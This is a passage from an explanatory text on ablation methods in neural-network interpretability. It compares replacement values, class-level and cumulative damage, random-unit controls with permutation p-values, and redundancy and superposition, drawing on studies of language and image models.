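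Resampling gives 0.02 on average, because half of the random draws have the same grammatical number as the original sentence and do no damage, while the other half change the activity by 0.2 and so score 0.04. Counterfactual replacement always swaps singular and plural, so it always scores 0.04. This is four times the damage done by replacing the activity with its mean, which moves it only halfway to the value for the wrong number.

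### Choosing the constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion, which is the loss of the unit's information about the input, and spoofing, which is the harm done by the replacement value itself. The replacement value may cause later layers to treat the input as a different one, as when a singular sentence receives the activity of a plural one. It may also conflict with the rest of the model's activity in a way that never occurred in training, as when a unit whose value is normally 5 is set to zero.

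Only deletion shows what the unit contributed. To keep spoofing as low as possible, Li and Janson choose the constant that minimises expected loss:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x of L(M(x; a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x; a) is its output with the unit fixed at a, and L is a loss that measures how far apart the two are. Since L uses the model's own output as the reference, an ablation that corrected some of the model's mistakes would still count as damage.

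There is generally no formula for a*, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the unit's mean and adjusting the constant on one small batch of inputs at a time. For the invented unit with its linear readout, the search would stay at the mean. In a real network the best constant may not be the mean, for example because a unit has two common levels of activity and its mean is a value between them that it seldom takes.

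No replacement value that is independent of the input does less damage on average than a*. Zero and the mean are constants, and a* is by definition at least as good as any constant. Resampling uses a different value each time, so its expected damage is an average over many constants, which cannot be lower than the damage from the best one. Neither a* nor these other values contain information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that of a* to spoofing. This argument does not cover counterfactual replacement, because π(x) shares most of its words with x and the new value can still carry information about them.

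Li and Janson compared the methods in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They ablated its feed-forward layers and its attention heads, the parts that move information between words. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their reasoning, spoofing caused nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component.

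The choice of method also changed which components looked important. Li and Janson used counterfactual replacement as a reference, because sentences that differ only in their names are unlikely to produce strange combinations of activity. The ranking from optimal ablation correlated with the counterfactual ranking at 0.907, compared with about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.590 for zero ablation. They ablated whole heads and layers, so the figures may differ for single neurons.

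Optimal ablation takes more computation than the other methods because it requires a separate search for each component. When a researcher removes several components together, the best constant for each depends on which others are missing, so she can't simply reuse the constants she found for each component alone. The result is also specific to the inputs used in the search. For example, a constant may replace a unit almost perfectly on sentences about Mary and John but fail on other text.

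### Which method does the most damage

The ranking of the methods varies from model to model. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated randomly chosen units in the attention layers of four transformers. They replaced each unit's activation with zero, its mean, a resampled value or its most common value, which they call its peak. Most units had activations spread evenly around zero, so their mean and peak were both close to zero. A minority did not, including one unit with a peak on each side of zero.

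When Pochinkov and colleagues removed half the units from Mistral 7B, a language model, its accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 60.1% to 51.3% if they replaced the units' activations with peak values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. With resampled values, it fell to between 17.9% and 27.0%. They took those values from random characters, random words or machine-generated text, so their method differs slightly from the resampling in the table above, which draws on the same kind of input as the test. In an image classifier, peak values, means and zeros gave results too close to tell apart.

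With 90% of the units removed from RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, the best ablation method depended on how the effect was scored. Zero ablation gave the highest accuracy, at 11.2%, but using values resampled from random words gave the lowest loss.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) compared zero and mean ablation in reward models, which are language models trained to score responses as people would. Developers use these scores to train chatbots. Tanwar and Atanasova trained six base models for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and repeated the training three times with different random seeds. They ablated the neurons with the highest average activity, usually the top 10%. These neurons' average activity is far from zero, so the example of the invented unit suggests that zeroing them would do more harm than setting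 them to their means.

Accuracy was lower after zero ablation than after mean ablation in nine of the 18 combinations of base model and training objective, and higher in the other nine. Accuracy also varied more after mean ablation in 17 of the 18, so Tanwar and Atanasova used zero ablation in their other experiments. Its consistency makes models easier to compare, but it does not show that zero is the better replacement. Zeroing the invented unit, for example, would do the same misleading damage every time.

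One of the mean-ablated models correctly identified which of two responses people preferred only 6.7% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so lost information alone can't explain this result. The replacement values presumably either reversed the model's preferences or left most pairs with tied scores that counted as errors. In either case, the result is weak evidence of what the ablated neurons normally contribute.

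*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* makes the largest comparison of tasks, and tests whether different kinds of reasoning depend on different neurons. The tasks cover four domains: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The researchers took the neurons with the highest attribution on one task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They then ran the model on a problem from a different task, setting these neurons to the values they would have on an altered version of that problem. For "132 − 129 =", the altered version is "130 − 129 =", which changes the answer from 3 to 1.

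Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points across six models when the second task was in the same domain as the first, and by 2.5 points when it was in another domain. The difference was statistically reliable for neurons from three of the four domains. For social reasoning neurons, the losses were 7.9 and 2.0 points, a difference in the same direction but not statistically reliable (p = 0.074).

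To check that the result did not depend on counterfactual values, the researchers repeated the experiment in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, using means and zeros instead. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain, with the loss on tasks in other domains in brackets.

| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
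| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

Under all three methods, ablating the neurons did more damage within their own domain than in others, which supports the claim that the domains rely on partly separate neurons. Substituting counterfactual values did two to eight times as much damage as mean or zero ablation, and which of those two did more damage varied by domain.

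According to the paper, counterfactual values actively mislead the model by pushing it towards the wrong answer. How the neurons were selected may also have contributed. Their attribution scores estimated the effect of counterfactual replacement, so the selection favoured neurons on which this method would work well.

### Damage to all classes and damage to one

The choice of score matters as much as the choice of replacement value. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance, measuring damage over all classes together. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* repeats that measurement and also scores each class separately. Its main example is AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

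One feature map in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to beds. Setting its weights and bias to zero lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 points on bedrooms. Each class had 200 test images, so the overall drop is the average of the drops for the 365 classes. An overall drop of 0.2 points therefore equals about 73 points summed over all classes, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for roughly half of them.

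Other units in the same layer showed the same pattern. Removing one that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, yet no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

The relation between selectivity and damage depended on how damage was scored. Removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to accuracy on the worst-affected class. A simple classifier trained on the selectivity of units in three copies of the network correctly predicted that class for 38% of the units in two other copies, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes.

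The researchers also removed units in groups. For a given class, they first removed the unit whose absence lowered the score for that class most, then the unit that lowered it most when also removed, and so on. Averaged over all classes, removing five units this way lowered the class's score by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing units in random order made a negligible difference.

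This reply confirms that removing a selective unit usually has little effect on overall accuracy, but it overturns the inference that selective units are therefore unimportant. A unit can be important for recognising bedrooms and irrelevant to most of the other 364 classes, so an average over all classes will hide its importance.

The experiment with groups of units shows only that a few units can be very important to a class. The researchers chose the ten units by how much damage removing them caused, so the result doesn't show that the ten units most selective for the class would also be very important.

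Some of the 365 classes will lose accuracy by chance, so picking the worst-hit class also biases the measured drop upwards. To control for this, the researchers randomly rotated the layer's activation space, so that each new axis mixed many units, and ablated along one new axis at a time. The worst-hit classes lost less accuracy in this test than when the researchers removed actual units. Chance drops would affect both tests, so the extra loss from removing units reflects something about the units themselves.

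How much a class depends on single units also varies with training. The researchers trained another version of AlexNet, switching off a random half of the last layer's feature maps in each training batch. Removing any one of these maps afterwards did much less damage to the worst-hit class. This network's overall accuracy was 2% lower, and single units in the layer before became more important to particular classes. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activity, also reduced the worst-class damage in every convolutional layer. Results from one network therefore may not hold for another trained differently.

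### Scores with no room to fall

An ablation can't lower a score much if the score is already near its minimum. This floor effect limits what one can learn from the experiment in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* on neurons selective for the roles words play in a sentence. The study scored its four models by F1, which measures how closely the words in the model's answer match those in the right answer, from 0 to 100%. On the questions used to test the ablations, F1 before any neurons were removed was 2.2%, 6.2%, 7.6% and 5.4%, from the smallest model to the largest.

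The scores for individual roles were sometimes lower still. Subtracting the reported change from the score after removal gives the starting score. For questions about location, this was 0% in the two smallest models, so removing the location neurons could not have lowered it. For questions about manner, it was 0% in three of the four models. The lack of damage in these cases is therefore no evidence that the neurons were unimportant. In the smallest model, removing the neurons for the doer of an action reduced F1 on that role from 2.9% to zero, so a drop of just 2.9 points was a complete loss of the model's measured ability on these questions.

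Only removing the neurons selective for expressions of time lowered the score for their own role in all four models. Every score for this role is a multiple of about 2.44 points, which is consistent with 41 questions, each answered entirely right or entirely wrong. If so, the losses amount to one or two questions. They also come from a single training run per model.

When a model is already confident, saturation can hide the damage from an ablation. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and an ablation lowers its logit margin by 3. If the margin was 8, the probability of the right answer falls only from 99.97% to 99.33%. If the margin was 1, the probability falls from 73% to 12% and the answer changes. Accuracy falls only in the second case, so it doesn't reflect the damage in the first, just as it barely reflected the lost signal in the layer of 100 units.

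Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, describe neurons whose importance such scores could easily miss. They trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions, and it fills in 98.4% of cells correctly. In its last feed-forward layer, they found a small set of neurons that each detect when only one digit remains possible for a particular cell and raise that digit's logit. But the layer's input already strongly favours the correct digit, so these neurons mostly amplify an answer that earlier layers have reached. Removing one could lower the digit's logit considerably without changing the model's choice.

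Averaging over all cells would make the effect even harder to see. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, so removing a neuron that was essential for its own cell but irrelevant to the rest could lower average accuracy by at most about 1.2 percentage points. A proper test would compare the logit for the neuron's own cell with those for other cells on the same board.

Kniazev and Fijalkow used several scores together in a test of earlier layers. Probes had shown that the model represents whether each digit is already present in each row, column and box. For each of 300 boards, the researchers took a later board on which the next cell had been filled. They copied the activity that represented the new digit's presence in that cell's row, column and box from the later board into the model's activity for the earlier one. If the model used this information, it should no longer place the digit in that cell.

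The logit for the original move averaged 16.8 before the intervention and fell by about 25 when they intervened at layer 4. The model's preferred move also changed in 99% of cases. The lower logit alone wouldn't prove this, because lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. For interventions at layers 3 and 4, the new move was also legal on the original board 73% to 76% of the time, so the model usually still followed the rules. The intervention was a form of counterfactual replacement, in which the model received false evidence that a digit was already in place. The large fall in the logit shows that later layers use this information, but the fall is larger than one would expect if the information were simply missing.

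### Ratios and absolute effects

Researchers can compare the damage from chosen units with the damage from other units using either a ratio or a difference. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* varied the share of neurons replaced with counterfactual values in Qwen2.5-32B. Replacing the top 0.05% lowered accuracy by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points across domains. Replacing the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. As the set grew, the neurons became less specific to their domain when measured by the ratio between the two losses, which fell from 12.9 to 2.6, but more specific when measured by the difference, which rose from 13.8 to 26.4 points.

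An effect can also be tiny in absolute terms even when the ratio is large. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish two meanings of one word, such as a financial bank and a river bank. They called a neuron sense-selective if its average activity for the two meanings differed by more than two standard deviations. Fewer than 1% of neurons met this threshold. They set each of these neurons to its mean activity, then did the same to equal numbers of random neurons and of neurons that respond similarly to both meanings.

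Ait Hou and Hwa scored the effect of removing neurons by KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next word move from their original values. In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing sense-selective neurons had three to five times the effect of removing either control group. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it had only 1.2 to 2.1 times the effect. The divergences were between 0.0001 and 0.001. If they are in nats, a standard inequality implies that even a divergence of 0.001 moves at most 2.2 percentage points of probability between words, on average. They expected small effects because they removed only about 50 of several thousand neurons.

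To test whether the neurons affect one meaning more than the other, they measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. They labelled the two meanings of each of 53 words A and B, and removed 142 neurons per group from GPT-2. The table shows the change in perplexity, and a positive number means the model's predictions got worse.

| Neurons removed | Change on meaning A | Change on meaning B |
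|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Alike for both meanings | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Ait Hou and Hwa define specificity as the size of the difference between the two changes, and report that removing sense-selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as removing neurons that respond similarly to both meanings. This figure averages the two selective groups, and most of it comes from meaning B. The neurons for meaning A have a specificity of 0.66, about twice the random group's 0.32. The random group scores 0.32 because removing its neurons improved predictions for A more than for B, and the measure ignores the direction of the change. The clearest evidence is therefore the rise of 2.62 for meaning B, far larger than any change in the control groups. For meaning A, removing random neurons changed perplexity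 more than removing the neurons selected for it.

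## Random-unit controls

Removing units can harm a network even when those units have nothing to do with the concept under test. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for units that support reasoning in ten language models. In one, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they ablated the 1% of units that responded most distinctively to hard arithmetic, and the model's score on multiple-choice maths questions fell from 48.8% to 39.8%. Ablating the same number of random units lowered the score to 39.4%, so the nine-point drop does not show that the selected units matter for reasoning.

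A random-unit control removes the same number of randomly chosen units to show how much damage comes from losing that many units, whatever they respond to. If removing the selected units does clearly more damage, something about those particular units accounts for the difference.

### Drawing and matching the random sets

The researcher decides which units are eligible for the random sets, then draws many sets from them, each the same size as the selected set. She ablates the selected set and each random set on the same inputs, with the same kind of replacement value, and scores the damage in the same way. She then compares the selected set's effect with the range of random effects.

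The choice of units eligible for the random set matters because units differ in ways unrelated to the concept. In the image classifiers that Morcos and colleagues studied, for example, ablations in early layers did more damage. If the selected units were mostly in early layers and the random ones came from the whole network, the selected set would do more damage even if its selectivity were irrelevant. To prevent this, the random set can include the same number of units from each layer as the selected set. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* uses this control, so a difference in layers can't explain why disabling grammar neurons had over ten times the effect of disabling random ones.

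The random units should also be about as active as the selected ones, because zeroing changes a highly active unit more. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) pushed the activity of Llama-3.3-70B off course while the model wrote, and counted how often it explicitly corrected itself. The study then ablated 26 units associated with self-correction, taken from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a model's activity as a large number of mostly inactive units. The rate of self-correction fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random sets of 26 units that were active about as often and as strongly instead raised the rate slightly, from 3.8% to 4.2%.

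Ablating units with large weights can also do more damage for reasons unrelated to the concept. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) studies a small set of "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse. To test whether large weights alone explain the collapse, the paper ablates an equal number of neurons chosen for the size of their weights. It also ablates random neurons drawn from one type of component at a time, such as the output side of the feed-forward layers, in case some components are more fragile than others.

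Random units can be matched to the selected ones too closely. With a linear readout, ablating random units that had the same outgoing weights to the answer and the same change in activity would do the same damage by construction, so the comparison could never show an effect. The researcher should therefore match the average activity and the overall size of the outgoing weights, but not the weight to the particular answer or the difference in activity between the concept and other inputs.

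### How many random sets a test needs

Suppose the selection method is no better at finding damaging units than a random draw. The selected set and the m random sets are then m + 1 draws of the same kind, and if one ranks them by damage, the selected set is equally likely to take any place. If b random sets do at least as much damage as the selected set, it takes place b + 1. The probability of ranking that high or higher by chance is the permutation p-value:

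p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

With three random sets, the p-value cannot fall below 1/4, no matter how much more damage the selected set does. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random sets, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99.

Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that using b/m instead, the share of random sets that did at least as much damage, makes false positives too common. With three random sets, b/m is zero whenever the selected set does the most damage, which happens a quarter of the time by chance. With 20 random sets and a threshold of 0.05, the false positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%.

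*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the added ones is exact if the random draws all differ from one another and from the original. If draws can repeat, the formula slightly overstates p. This hardly matters for sets of units, because there are about 75 million ways to choose even five units from 100.

Testing many concepts requires more random sets. Phipson and Smyth give the example of a researcher who tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. With b/m, about 30 genes would have a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests could remove them. With the right formula, a researcher who tested 67 grammatical rules and divided the 0.05 threshold by 67 would need at least 1,339 random sets for any rule to pass.

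### Testing over sets and testing over items

Some studies can report very small p-values with only a few random sets of units because their tests treat the test items, not the sets, as the sample. For instance, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compares targeted and random ablations with paired t-tests over 100 pieces of text.

Suppose that removing the selected units lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 73%, while removing three random sets, one at a time, lowers it to 77% on average. With 10,000 test sentences, the four-point difference is more than six standard errors from zero, so the p-value is below one in a billion. The difference between these particular sets would almost certainly recur with new sentences. But the test doesn't measure how much random sets vary, and a fourth one might have lowered accuracy to 70%.

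AlKhamissi and colleagues used three random sets per model and reported p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for the damage from removing selective units. A permutation test with three random sets can't give a p-value below 1/4. But they repeated the experiment in ten models, which strengthens their evidence. If the selected set did more damage than all three random sets in every model, the probability of that happening by chance would be (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million. Readers can't check whether it did, because the paper gives only the average of the three random results.

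### Units that respond to sentences

To find language-selective units, AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted a procedure neuroscientists use to locate the language areas of a person's brain. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words. They recorded the residual stream after every layer and counted each coordinate at each layer as a unit. They then compared the size of each unit's activity in the two conditions using Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. The units with the highest t-values in favour of sentences were the most selective. In a Llama model with 131,072 units, the top 1% contains 1,310.

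Ablating the most selective 1% of units severely damaged the models' language. In one demonstration, all five intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool" after its selective units were ablated, but it still gave the usual ending when the same number of random units were ablated instead. The random ablation did change Gemma-2B's ending, to "jumped over the lazy lamb".

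AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested ten models on three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding. Removing the selective units lowered the average score across models and benchmarks from 73.3% to 44.8%, while removing random units lowered it to 70.9%. Removing selective units can therefore change behaviour a great deal. Morcos and colleagues may have got different results partly because they removed units one at a time rather than hundreds together.

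The control has two weaknesses. AlKhamissi and colleagues drew the random units from the whole of each model, while the selective units were clustered in certain layers, so some of the damage from removing the selective units may be due to their location rather than their selectivity. Averaging over three random sets can also hide an unusual one. In Gemma-2B, removing a random 0.5% of units lowered the score by 0.8 points, but removing 1% lowered it by 9.5. The larger loss could mean that the model is fragile in general, or that one of the three sets happened to include a few crucial units. Publishing the result for each set would help to distinguish these explanations.

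### Weaker results for reasoning and social inference

The same method worked less well for other abilities. To find reasoning units, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared activity on 100 hard sums, such as 151 + 192, and 100 easy ones. They then ablated the top 1% of units and tested the models on 4,914 maths questions with four possible answers. Across ten models, accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 when random units were ablated. They report signs of specialisation in three models. In one of these, Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, removing the selected units lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, while removing random ones raised it by 1.3. Two other models scored 24.8% and 28.0% before ablation, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so ablation could hardly lower their scores.

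For social inference, the researchers looked for units that respond more to stories about a person's false belief than to stories about an outdated photograph or map. They found signs of specialisation in four of the ten models. Some test questions asked where a character would look for an object that had moved while the character was away. Removing the selected units lowered Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct's accuracy on these questions from 51% to 18%, and removing random units also lowered it to 18%. On questions about characters who had seen the object move, accuracy rose from 86% to 98% without the selected units and to 97% without the random ones. Both ablations apparently biased the model towards one kind of answer. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, removing random units lowered the overall score by 17.1 points, compared with 3.8 for the selected units.

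These results are weak evidence that models lack specialised units for social inference. The selection used only ten stories of each kind, and the top 1% would contain hundreds of units even if no unit had a real preference. If most of the selected units were chosen by chance, ablating them would be much like ablating random units. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* later found clearer specialisation for reasoning. It used larger models, chose feed-forward neurons by attribution and tested them on many more tasks, so it is hard to tell which of these changes explains the clearer result.

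### The number of units removed

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, applied the method to 67 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement, in seven language models. For each phenomenon, they had 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They used half of the pairs to find the units that were most active for grammatical sentences relative to ungrammatical ones. They then set these units to zero and measured how often the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in the other half. As a control, they averaged the results of zeroing four random sets of units.

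The table shows the percentage points lost in each study as more units are removed. The figures for language-selective units are averages over the ten models and three benchmarks in the study by AlKhamissi and colleagues.

| Units selected for | Share removed | Selected | Random | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.125% | 12.3 | 0.3 | 12.1 | 46 |
| Language | 0.25% | 17.5 | 0.4 | 17.0 | 42 |
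| Language | 0.5% | 25.5 | 0.8 | 24.7 | 32 |
| Language | 1% | 28.5 | 2.4 | 26.1 | 12 |
| Grammar | 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 | 5.5 |
| Grammar | 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 | 4.5 |
| Grammar | 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 | 1.2 |

The ratio of damage from removing selected units to damage from removing random units falls as the sets grow. For grammar, the difference also shrinks at 5%. Removing ten times as many random units did 13 times as much damage, but removing ten times as many selected units did less than three times as much.

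The invented layer of 100 units shows one reason. With equal readout weights, removing the five most selective units lowers the signal by 5, compared with an average of 1.675 for five random ones. The other 95 units are weakly tuned, and removing each one lowers the signal by only 0.3. Removing the top 50 units therefore lowers it by 18.5, compared with an average of 16.75 for a random 50. Removing all 100 gives the same reduction of 33.5 either way, because the two sets are identical. The contrast must shrink as the selection grows to include less selective units.

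Ablation can also push scores close to their floor. Choosing between two sentences at random gives 50%, and several models tested by AlKhamissi and colleagues scored close to 50% on one benchmark after losing 1% of their units. Removing enough random units also destroys a model's performance. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored zero on all four benchmarks once nearly 10% of its neurons were ablated at random. A comparison at that size would show no difference between any two sets of neurons.

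A very small set can be equally misleading. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' experiment, removing 0.125% of the units from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered performance by only 1.6 points when the units were language-selective and 0.1 when they were random. At 1%, the losses were 21.2 and 1.0 points. A researcher who tested only the smaller set might have concluded that language-selective units hardly matter in this model. Reporting the full curve of loss against set size shows where the selected and random sets begin to differ and where they converge, and prevents researchers from reporting only the size that best supports their claim.

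Averages over models can also hide differences between them. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues removed the top 1% of units, accuracy fell by 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but by an average of only 3.9 in the other five models. In DeepSeek it fell by 0.8 points, less than the average drop of 1.7 points across all seven models when random units were removed.

The contrast also depended on the replacement value. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the test at 1%, setting every ablated unit to the average activity of all units in all layers on grammatical sentences. Removing selected units then lowered performance by 7.88 points, and removing random ones lowered it by 5.82. They call this mean ablation, but it doesn't set each unit to its own mean. A unit whose activity is normally far from the overall average would still change a lot, so the random sets may have done more damage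 because the replacement value was unsuitable.

### Removing successive blocks of units

This kind of curve is cumulative, because the top 5% includes the top 1%. To see what each part of the ranking contributes, a researcher can divide it into equal blocks and ablate one block at a time. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, did this in a network that feeds its activity back into itself at each step. The network controls a simulated agent that earns a reward by stopping in a particular zone of a track. On half the trials no cue marks the zone, so the network has to work out the agent's location from its speed.

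Hawes and Nolan ranked the network's 512 neurons by how strongly their activity correlated with location. They inactivated successive blocks of eight neurons and random blocks of eight, and recorded where the agent stopped. All the blocks were the same size, so the number of neurons removed can't explain any difference in their effects.

Hawes and Nolan silenced the signals from one neuron at a time to the rest of the recurrent network and measured how far the most likely stopping point moved. A neuron's tuning did not fully predict this effect, since neurons with similar activity could affect the stopping point very differently. When Hawes and Nolan chose neurons by their measured effect, they could shift the stopping point predictably by changing fewer than 2% of the neurons. They needed larger groups when they chose neurons by their contribution to the main patterns of activity that represent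 location.

Hawes and Nolan also took the 16 neurons most correlated with location, and separately inactivated the eight with more influence and the eight with less. Unlike a random control, this compares groups of the same size with similar tuning. But choosing neurons by measured influence has an advantage over choosing them by tuning, because influence is itself measured by ablation. They measured influence at a constant speed and tested the groups in ordinary trials with varying speeds, so the test didn't simply repeat the measurement.

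### When the control misleads

If most units in a network contribute little to its output, ablating almost any important set will do more damage than ablating a random one. Greater damage therefore doesn't show that a set is specific to the concept used to choose it. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language-selective units can't understand its input, and so can't perform any task given in words. Their control shows that these units matter much more than random ones, but not that they matter only for language.

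A stricter control ablates units known to be important for something else. The experiments in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* have this control built in, because every set of ablated neurons was important for some task. General importance therefore can't easily explain why ablating each set did the most damage in its own domain.

The opposite error occurs when the random units carry the same information as the selected ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that some of their random units may also have been language-selective. In their experiment, this would only have understated the difference, but in other cases it could hide a real effect. Comparing the selected units with units that respond similarly to both conditions, as Ait Hou and Hwa did for word meanings, reduces the problem.

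Sometimes no set of units stands out because all units contribute equally. Suppose the invented layer had 100 weakly tuned units and no highly selective ones. Any five units would supply 5% of the signal, so removing the five highest-ranked units would do the same damage as removing a random five. Testing more random sets would not reveal a difference, even though the network could only guess without the layer. Finding that removing selected units does no more damage than removing random ones is therefore not evidence that the selected units have no role.

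## Distributed and redundant information

A network that keeps working without its most selective units either gets the same information from other units or doesn't use that information. The other units may be exact copies of the selective ones, or the information may be spread over many weakly tuned units or over units that each carry several concepts. Removing one unit at a time often gives the same result in all these cases. Cumulative ablation, which removes more and more units without restoring any, can distinguish some of these cases.

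### Copies, weak tuning, superposition and disuse

Suppose a network must signal a quantity s that is either +1 or −1, and four units are exact copies, each with activity s + n, where n is the same noise in all four. If the readout adds them up, the sum is 4(s + n). Zeroing one copy leaves 3(s + n), which has the same sign on every input, so accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy falls to chance only when the last copy is zeroed. The logit margin, however, shrinks by a quarter of its original size with each removal.

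Weakly tuned units, by contrast, each have their own noise, so removing any one lowers accuracy. With k units like the weakly tuned ones in the 100-unit layer, accuracy is Φ(0.3√k), which gives 99.87% for 100 units, 98.3% for 50, 93.3% for 25 and 82.9% for 10. The decline is gradual, and no single unit has an outsized effect.

When each unit carries several concepts, a layer can store more concepts, or features, than it has units. This arrangement is called superposition. Each feature has its own direction in activity space, and the directions overlap because there are too many of them to all be at right angles. Two units can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

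f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The readout scores each feature by multiplying every unit's activity by the feature's weight for that unit and adding the products. When only feature 2 is active, it scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, so the readout identifies it correctly. Zeroing the second unit changes the activity to (−0.5, 0). Features 2 and 3 then both score 0.25, so the readout can't distinguish them. Feature 1 is unaffected because its weight for the second unit is zero.

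In a larger layer, one feature can extend over hundreds of units. If the activity lies along the feature's direction f, zeroing a set A of units lowers the feature's score from 1 to

1 − (the sum of fᵢ² over the units in A)

The squared weights of a direction add up to 1, so the sum of the squared weights of the ablated units is the share of the feature that ablation removes. If a feature is spread evenly over 200 units, removing one unit lowers its score by 0.5% and removing 20 lowers it by 10%. Cumulative ablation also tends to damage several concepts together, because other features use the same units.

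Finally, the readout may never have needed the selective units, as when their outgoing weights are zero. Removing all of them then changes nothing.

| Arrangement | Removing one unit | Removing units cumulatively |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Same accuracy, smaller margin | Same accuracy until the last copy goes, then chance |
| Many weakly tuned units | Almost no change | Gradual decline |
| Superposition | Slight damage to several concepts | Several concepts decline together |
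| Selective units that the readout doesn't use | No change | No change, even with all of them gone |

A further test is to remove everything except the selective units. If they are copies of what the readout uses, the network can still work with them alone. If the readout doesn't use them, the network fails, even though a probe can still find the information in them.

Real networks can mix these arrangements, and a curve can also be flat because later layers compensate for the loss. Even so, cumulative ablation can change the conclusion. *Selectivity considered harmful* describes a 2018 experiment by Amjad, Liu and Geiger in which removing single units gave results that agreed with Morcos and colleagues, but removing units cumulatively suggested that selectivity was beneficial. The difference suggests redundancy, because removing units that the readout doesn't use would have no effect in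 either test.

### Fixed readouts and refitted readers

In many experiments on redundancy, researchers remove some units and train a new probe or decoder on the rest. The new probe or decoder can shift its weights to whichever units still carry the information, but this doesn't test the network's own readout.

Suppose units A and B are exact copies, and the network's readout has a weight of 1 on A and 0 on B. Zeroing A reduces the network's accuracy to chance. A reader refitted after the removal uses B and is as accurate as before, so a researcher who relied on it would call A dispensable even though the network depends on A completely. The refitted reader would give the same result if the network's readout used only B. Its accuracy shows that the information remains after the removal, but not which unit the network was using.

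A fixed probe, like the one Blicharz and Grunwald used on BERT, is a stricter test because its weights can't change to compensate. To find out what the network itself uses, a researcher has to leave its later weights unchanged and measure the network's output.

### The sentiment neuron

The distinction matters for the sentiment neuron, one of the best-known selective units in a language model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described a model trained to predict the text of about 86 million Amazon reviews. The model was a single-layer LSTM, a network that reads text in sequence and updates an internal state. One unit of that state, the sentiment neuron, strongly predicted whether a review was positive or negative.

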